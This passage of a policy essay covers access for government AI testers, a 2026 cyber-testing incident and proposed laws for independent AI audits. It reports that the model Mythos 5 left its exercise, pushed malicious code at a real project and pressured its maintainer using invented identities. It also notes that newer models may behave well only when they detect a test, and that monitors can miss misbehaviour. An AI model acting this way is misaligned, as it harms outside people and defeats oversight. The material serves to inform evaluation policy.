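Waiting for an American review to finish also leaves UK AISI less time to test. The June restrictions lasted 18 days. If a developer allowed four weeks for testing before a launch and the American review took 18 days, UK AISI would have 10 days left. That is enough for its first tier of tests, which is mostly automatic, but not for experts to probe the model by hand. The two governments avoided this problem in 2024, when their institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 at the same time.

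The request may explain what happened with Mythos 5.1, but this is not certain. Anthropic announced that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model, and that it was working with the government to admit others, including foreign partners. That fits the request, and according to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have followed it. But Anthropic declined to comment, and Bloomberg reported that the company gave UK AISI no explanation.

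#### The letter to Parliament

Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged the gap in a September letter to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. MPs got a direct answer about a named model, something another committee had struggled to get in 2024.

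OpenAI's cooperation is hard to reconcile with the claim that American review had come first for every new frontier model, unless the Americans had finished reviewing Astra before the British began. Neither government has said whether that happened.

De Zoete argued that the institute could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This is reasonable for capability, because when several developers reach a new level of skill at about the same time, a test of one model is a rough guide to the others. But the argument does not extend to how a model behaves. Testing an OpenAI model instead of Mythos 5, for example, would not have revealed that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 improper actions that testers recorded in the institute's exercises that July, in which six other models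 also took part.

### How access stands in December

The dispute was awkward for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who was at the United Nations in New York that week proposing that Britain act as an "honest broker" on AI and that UK AISI play a leading part. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported in *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

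Less than three weeks after Politico's story, the White House restored the UK's access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

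That example is limited evidence, because Gemini is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also notes that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The institute's own study of the July exercises is better evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Mythos 5.1 and on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released two days before Politico's story. The researchers could read both models' full reasoning text and had switched off their cybersecurity filters, which ordinary customers cannot do. British testers therefore had privileged access to models at the centre of the dispute, but only after Anthropic had released them.

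The October arrangement appears still to hold in early December 2026, but it rests on an understanding between governments that either the White House or a developer could end. Britain now needs the developer's permission to test a model early and, in practice, Washington's as well. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

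### The framework, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House has published very little about its own reviews. Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to advanced models. Officials finalised the framework in August, but on 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell how long the government may keep a model, which agency decides when a review is over, or whether allied institutes have to wait. Developers negotiating with UK AISI may know these details even though the institute does not.

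The next document was public but brief. On 29 September, after weeks of reports about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems, the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, signed the one-page White House accord. They promised "four layers of controls and audits" to check that their models act as intended. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force* names three of them:

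- the company's own evaluations
- audits by an outside firm
- reviews by the company's board of directors

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and to work to keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

Several layers of checks can catch more faults than one. If a company's own tests miss 30% of faults, and an outside firm and the board each miss 30% of what reaches them, only 2.7% of faults get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But that figure holds only if the three make unrelated mistakes. A board that relies on the company's test results will tend to miss whatever the tests missed, and so will an auditor who sees only what the company provides. None of the three layers involves a government tester, who might bring evidence from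 elsewhere.

The accord gives the government no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reported in November that his administration had not said how it would check whether the companies keep their promises.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Its main task is to keep America ahead in AI, but it is also meant to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the companies. That gives advocacy groups a place to bring complaints. None of the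 four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

### CAISI moves towards the White House

CAISI has a role in the August framework, but by autumn it was poorly equipped to fill it. It had lost staff, had been without a permanent director since July, and still could not publish its assessments. It had also been renamed CAISSI, with the final "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence".

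On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to CNA, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made.

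Cairncross had helped to stop CAISI's publications, his office had asked developers to hold models back from UK AISI, and senior CAISI staff would now answer to him. One official could therefore influence what American testers worked on, whether the public saw their results, and when British testers could check them.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. That could make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a softened report, because the Commerce Department and the White House can each blame the other. With a formal chain of command, Congress can at least find out who was in charge.

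Critics fear that officials will alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others hope that being close to the president will bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. That hope is reasonable, because a test result is of little use unless it reaches someone who can act on it, and the June restrictions showed how much power the government has when it acts. CAISI also badly needs money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Britain set aside £240 million for its institute in 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. That is enough for more than three and a half years, which makes it easier to hire people and plan research.

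So far, though, there is more evidence for the fear. By early November the centre had neither a larger budget nor a permanent director, and publication had already stopped. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but one would be very hard to find without published results. ABC News contrasts the centre with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets standards.

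Politicised findings could also hurt a developer. An administration that has feuded with one company could want a harsh report on it and a gentle one on its rival. Publishing the reports would help against both kinds of distortion, and so would having a second state institute test the same model. A British report would make a distorted American one easier to recognise, so Americans also lose a safeguard when British testers have to wait.

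### One incident, two analyses

UK AISI's July exercises show what a second opinion can add, though in this case it came from a developer. The institute tested how well seven models could hack into simulated networks. It did 122 runs with internet access available and the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off, to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 runs, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

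UK AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and accepted part of the blame. It had allowed internet access without specifically telling the models not to use it against outsiders, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that a model would believe it could not succeed within the rules. The institute said it would tighten internet access and monitor future tests live. It also asked METR for an independent review, although UK AISI is one of METR's donors.

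Anthropic depended on the institute for evidence, when usually the institute depends on Anthropic. In August Anthropic said it was working with UK AISI to gather more details and wanted to examine the model's reasoning, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Mythos 5 and OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol deceived cybersecurity tests*. The two sides agreed that a few researchers at each could read the full transcripts, while a larger group would see versions without sensitive information. They discussed their findings but wrote separate analyses, which they published on 23 October. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* calls them a joint review, which obscures the fact that they were separate. Researchers from both sides kept working together through the dispute over Mythos 5.1.

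| | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it studied | The worst run, plus 100 new simulated scenarios | The worst run, plus eight others |
| Mythos 5 | Attempted an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs in the new scenarios | Began the attack in 83% of replays of the worst run |
| Other models | 0% to 32%, across seven models | 0% to 13%, across three models |
| Why newer Claude models did better | Perhaps because they recognised the test | Better alignment training may have contributed |

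The 60% and 83% figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. Anthropic restarted a run that was already going wrong, while UK AISI used new scenarios. Both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they compared and that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) accepts the basic facts, including that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, and rates the case about as serious as an earlier incident at Anthropic.

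UK AISI researchers replayed the worst run in a simulation and added notes to the model's summary of its work, stating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every replay, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", because the model's bad arguments always supported carrying on with the task. Anthropic had found a similar bias when it investigated another incident.

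The two organisations differ more about what would have happened outside the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reported that Anthropic stressed that the conditions did not represent any product it sells, and said its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. UK AISI was less reassured by monitoring, and pointed to Anthropic's earlier incident, in which one of the company's monitors would probably have missed the misbehaviour because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate. Both statements can be true, since they concern different incidents and perhaps different monitors.

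Anthropic and UK AISI disagree mainly about why newer models improved. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). UK AISI would not draw that conclusion. In its new scenarios, the attack rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, but the newer models were also much more likely to identify the scenario as an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave differently when it doesn't detect one.

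UK AISI's caution is justified, since its data cannot separate the two explanations. Each side also had a reason to prefer its own emphasis. Anthropic sells the newer models, and UK AISI looks less careless if the fault lies mainly in the model rather than in how the institute set up the exercise. UK AISI could compare models from two rival developers, which Anthropic would find difficult, but it did not have Anthropic's training records. Settling the question would require those records or a test realistic enough that the newer models do not recognise it as a test.

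## 2025 to 2028: laws and standards for independent review

Outside reviewers have so far worked mostly with developers' permission. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and the White House accord gives the government no way to enforce the promised audits. In 2025 and 2026, several legislatures and some evaluators tried to replace voluntary cooperation with rules. Many of their plans rely on an independent verification organisation (IVO), a body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems or developers against set criteria.

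### Five sets of rules

The European Union went first, with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Charnock and colleagues quote a clause that requires developers who sign the code to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Signatories may skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable search. Developers who don't sign must show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

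In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Laws passed that year in Connecticut and California create independent verification organisations (IVOs) but do not require anyone to use them.

A bill in Congress would go further than any state law. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (also called the FRONTIER AI Act) on 23 July 2026, according to Obernolte's office. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a yearly compliance audit for large frontier developers. The largest of these developers would also have to use licensed IVOs at least every six months, according to a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was still in committee in September.

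| | Who is reviewed | By whom | Compulsory? | From when | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign, for their most capable models | Outside evaluators the developer appoints | For signatories, with exceptions | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | No common fund; the developer makes the arrangements |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | An auditor the developer hires | Yes, every year | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later | The developer |
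| California SB 813 | Anyone who volunteers | IVOs the state designates | No | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The assessed party may pay, at market rates |
| Connecticut pilot | Anyone who volunteers an AI model | Up to five IVOs the state approves | No | 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large and very large frontier developers | Independent auditors; licensed IVOs for the largest | Yes, every year; at least every six months for the largest | Not yet law | Kalkar and colleagues mention no common fund |

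#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors the right to see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. METR has had to negotiate for such access. The developer may require auditors to read on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies.

The auditors have a narrower task, which is to judge whether the developer has met the act's requirements, mainly that it publish a safety framework and follow it. The act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, from setting danger thresholds to protecting model weights, but the developer chooses the thresholds. A company that promises little and keeps its promise can therefore pass. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and describe any material failure to comply,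 so the audit is riskier for a developer with an ambitious framework than for one with a lax framework.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as it safely can. The act does not give anyone the job of settling disputes about redactions, and the attorney general is entitled only to a copy with the permitted redactions.

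The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The act prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other, and it prohibits fees that depend on the result. But it doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers free use of a developer's models or a joint investment like the one Accenture and Anthropic have announced. If an individual auditor holds shares in the developer, the audit report must disclose the conflict, but the act doesn't expressly disqualify that person.

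The penalties are small. A first violation costs up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, and only the attorney general can enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The act may work better through embarrassment, because a published report of broken promises would interest customers and investors whatever the fine. The act does not give outside groups the right to sue, a right that Ayres and Braithwaite considered essential to tripartism.

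#### California and Connecticut

California's bill lost most of its force before it became law. An early version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have rewarded developers who volunteered for certification. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have tempted verifiers to compete to sell legal protection.

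The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The law requires a state agency to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. IVOs may charge the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Under an explicit provision of the law, no developer has to hire an IVO. Kalkar and colleagues report that a companion law will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

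Connecticut kept a modest version of the legal reward. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a company sued for injury or property damage can show the court that an IVO verified its model, but only for the harm the IVO checked. It can't use that evidence against the state, and it loses the right if it misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required.

Connecticut's act has each applicant to the pilot propose which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The state then approves up to five applicants. Kalkar and colleagues instead describe the pilot as using risk standards set by the state. The state could learn a good deal about which methods work from five organisations with different standards, but those organisations could also compete for customers by being lenient. To deter this, the act lets the state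 remove an IVO if a model it verified causes a harm the IVO had checked for and the failure exposes a serious fault in its methods. This threat is useful, but the state can carry it out only after the harm has happened.

The pilot should at least show whether companies will volunteer. The state must evaluate it by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts, and the evaluators may consider how much of the industry took part. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) set up a separate working group, which must report by February 2027 on the laws that create IVOs.

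### The Commission's powers

The European Commission has much stronger enforcement powers than Illinois. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, roughly 200 times the highest fine in Illinois.

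The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

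Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. The argument is serious because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If it succeeds, the regulator with the largest fines will have no authority over the most alarming incidents so far. The Illinois act is better drafted on this point because it requires a developer's framework to cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets round the developer's oversight. Developers must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

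### Standards from the evaluators

A law that requires an "independent" audit needs some account of what independence involves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, offered one in 2025 in a standard called AEF-1. Adan and colleagues list its conditions for a credible evaluation:

- access to the model, at least through open-ended questions and ideally to its internal workings
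- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests
- enough time to be thorough
- freedom to decide the scope and methods and how to present the results

Under the standard, people should also not take part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly hold equity in it, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This rule is stricter than the Illinois act, which relies on disclosure, but it doesn't cover the indirect tie created when an evaluator's donor has invested in a developer.

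AEF-1 is useful for judging an evaluation that has taken place. The Hugging Face investigation would do poorly on scope, because OpenAI set the dates and had to agree to the questions. But AEF-1 can't make a developer grant any of its conditions, and Adan and colleagues point out that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be worth judging. Laws could require developers to grant those conditions as a minimum.

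#### Levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for a profession of AI auditors comparable to the one that checks company accounts. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it. They also want auditors to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve, using four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What it offers | Recommendation |
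|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with much reliance on what the company says | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a view of company-wide risks | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible; needs research |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; needs research |

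Suppose a developer says that it monitors all its internal agents. An auditor working near the bottom of the scale might read a description of the monitoring system and test a sample of it. Further up, the auditor would want the system's records and interviews with the people who run it. At the top, the auditor would need to verify that the company hadn't faked the records. A reader who sees only the word "audited" can't tell which of these checks was done, so publishing the level would help even if no audit ever reached the fourth level.

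The proposal would also require auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, which would lapse when those assumptions stop being true, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a model about every two months, so a yearly audit in Illinois may be six models out of date by the time the next one is due. The audit of the company's procedures will probably stay valid longer than any finding about a particular model.

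To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop companies from choosing auditors they expect to be favourable, as well as cooling-off periods and disclosure of financial ties. An auditor who hopes to join OpenAI soon has a reason to review it leniently, and a waiting period weakens that reason. Cooling-off periods would also reduce the supply of auditors. If an evaluator hires ten people a year and half come from developers, a one-year rule would keep five of them off audit work when they start. Barring those five only from reviewing their former employer would keep more auditors available and remove most of their conflict of interest.

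Auditors also need oversight. Illinois requires them to have "demonstrated competence" but names no authority to designate them, so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants of American listed companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

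### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Illinois, California and the EU all let AI developers choose their own reviewers. Factories in Gujarat also chose their own auditors before the 2013 pollution experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues. Those auditors reported readings clustered just below the limit for particles in smoke, with only 7% of plants exceeding it, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

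The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, in which auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and their readings were re-checked. The fee covered the cost of real measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

False reports fell sharply, and emissions dropped by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Plants that could no longer buy favourable reports had to cut their emissions or risk a penalty.

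A lottery decided which plants entered the new system, so the change in auditing almost certainly caused these improvements. But the researchers tested the features only together, so a government that copied just the common fund might see much smaller improvements.

### What carries over to AI

Illinois forbids fees that depend on the findings, but auditors of Gujarat's factories were tempted to underreport even without such fees, because an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client. AI auditors face the same temptation. Suppose one makes $2 million a year from a developer and believes that a harsh report would cut its chance of being rehired from 90% to 50%. The harsh report would then cost it $800,000 on average (40% of $2 million), even though this year's fee is safe. That cost disappears if someone other than the developer assigns the auditor.

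Kalkar and colleagues find the same fault in the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed.

Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs many interchangeable auditors. If 50 firms are qualified, an auditor has a 2% chance of drawing the same developer next year and little reason to please it. If only two are qualified, the chance is 50%. AI evaluators also have different specialities. A lottery that sent SecureBio to look for deception and Apollo Research to look for biological risks would waste the expertise of both. An administrator could match evaluators to tasks by skill and draw lots only where several qualify, but some subjects may have no more than one qualified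 evaluator.

The re-checks transfer least well to AI. Two technicians who measure the same chimney should get about the same number, and the law sets a limit on that number. AI has few such measurements. UK AISI and Anthropic got quite different attack rates for Mythos 5, and neither was wrong. METR and Anthropic looked at the same evidence about the pace of research, and both were unsure what it meant. If a second team disagrees with the first, an AI regulator often can't tell whether the cause is dishonesty, a mistake or a reasonable difference of opinion.

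There are partial substitutes. A second team can rerun a fixed test on the same version of a model, or check whether a safety monitor raised the alarms the first team reported. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest a practice from forensic science, in which laboratories get test cases mixed in with their normal work and don't know which they are. A regulator could give an evaluator a model with a planted, hidden flaw and see whether the report mentions it. This would catch both careless and timid evaluators, but it needs the cooperation of a developer that can build such a model.

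Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant for breaking a legal limit, so an honest report had consequences. Most AI overseers lack this power. Under California's law, a developer that dislikes an honest report can choose not to volunteer again.

### Paying through a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues describe how a fund for AI evaluation might work. A law would require companies to pay fees in advance, based on how much evaluation their systems need. An administrator governed independently of developers and evaluators would collect the fees and choose the evaluator.

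Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. The administrator would first judge whether each plan was technically good enough, then compare prices only among those that were. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators for reaching milestones, such as finishing data collection, so their pay wouldn't depend on how many faults they found. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block.

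Each part of this has a precedent. Listed companies and brokers pay fees that fund the American accounting board. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their medicines. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about Meta's decisions on users' posts, and separate trustees protect the board's members from dismissal. But the Oversight Board relies on Meta to keep adding money to the trust, and Kalkar and colleagues see this as a reason to make payment compulsory.

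AI has far fewer payers than these cases. Thousands of companies support the accounting board, so it would lose little income if one stopped paying. If six AI developers each gave $50 million to a voluntary fund and one left, the fund would lose a sixth of its budget. Even a compulsory fund would depend on the industry as a whole, and its largest contributors could lobby legislators for lower fees. It would still be an improvement, because the evaluator could publish a harsh report on one developer without risking its own income.

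A fund also does not solve the problem of access. METR takes no fees from developers, but it still had difficulties at OpenAI over data, scope and redactions. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitration authority settle disputes over information, and that evaluators be allowed to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The second idea is easy to implement and could be the more valuable, since a developer would gain nothing by withholding records if "insufficient evidence" appeared in the public verdict.

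### Objections to licensing

Licensing could shrink a field that is already too small. Applicants for IVO status in California must document their qualifications and methods, which is easier for a large consultancy than for a new nonprofit. The two researchers who found OpenAI's agents exchanging tips on a German website did not need a licence, and independent review would suffer if people like them stopped looking for such behaviour.

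None of the state laws forbids unlicensed research, and California's definition of an auditor includes universities and nonprofits. Kalkar and colleagues would also scale the requirements to an organisation's size, license each organisation for particular kinds of work, and let small specialists join together under a lead organisation. These are good safeguards against licensing rules that directly exclude small or independent researchers. Indirect exclusion is harder to prevent, because developers may start to admit only licensed organisations and treat everyone else as an intruder. Safe harbours for independent researchers would therefore matter more once licences exist.

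Critics can also argue that established companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. California's working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies, alongside safety experts. The state has little choice, since much of the knowledge is inside those companies, but developers will therefore help write the standards for their own reviewers. Including engineers from rival companies offers some protection, because a rule that benefits one developer may disadvantage another. Illinois's audit duty is less of a concern for small developers because it starts at $500 million in revenue.

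Kalkar and colleagues also object that the laws focus on catastrophes. Illinois uses about the same threshold as California's SB 53, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and counts only harm from a single incident, so a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would not qualify. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would reportedly have let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent" risk on that scale. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers are thereby deciding what their own oversight covers, and that everyday harms get left out. Here too they would rather check particular uses, so a model might need verification for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

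Defenders of the narrow focus can reply that courts, medical regulators and employment law already deal with many everyday harms, while hardly anyone outside the developers is equipped to check for the rare and enormous ones. On this view, the few specialists available should concentrate on those. The argument is convincing for the next few years but weaker as a case for a permanent design. Auditing can also be broader. Connecticut's pilot covers injuries, property damage and breaches of privacy, and the plan by Brundage and colleagues includes addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm.

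A licence also gives power to whoever grants it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would grant licences, and in 2026 the White House ordered the department's testing centre to stop publishing its findings. An evaluator that embarrassed the administration might worry about losing its licence, even though PolicyRisk lists only misrepresentation and loss of independence as grounds for revoking one. Kalkar and colleagues note that the licensing body doesn't have to belong to the government. ABET, for example, is a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees, with published criteria, regular reassessment and a formal right of appeal.
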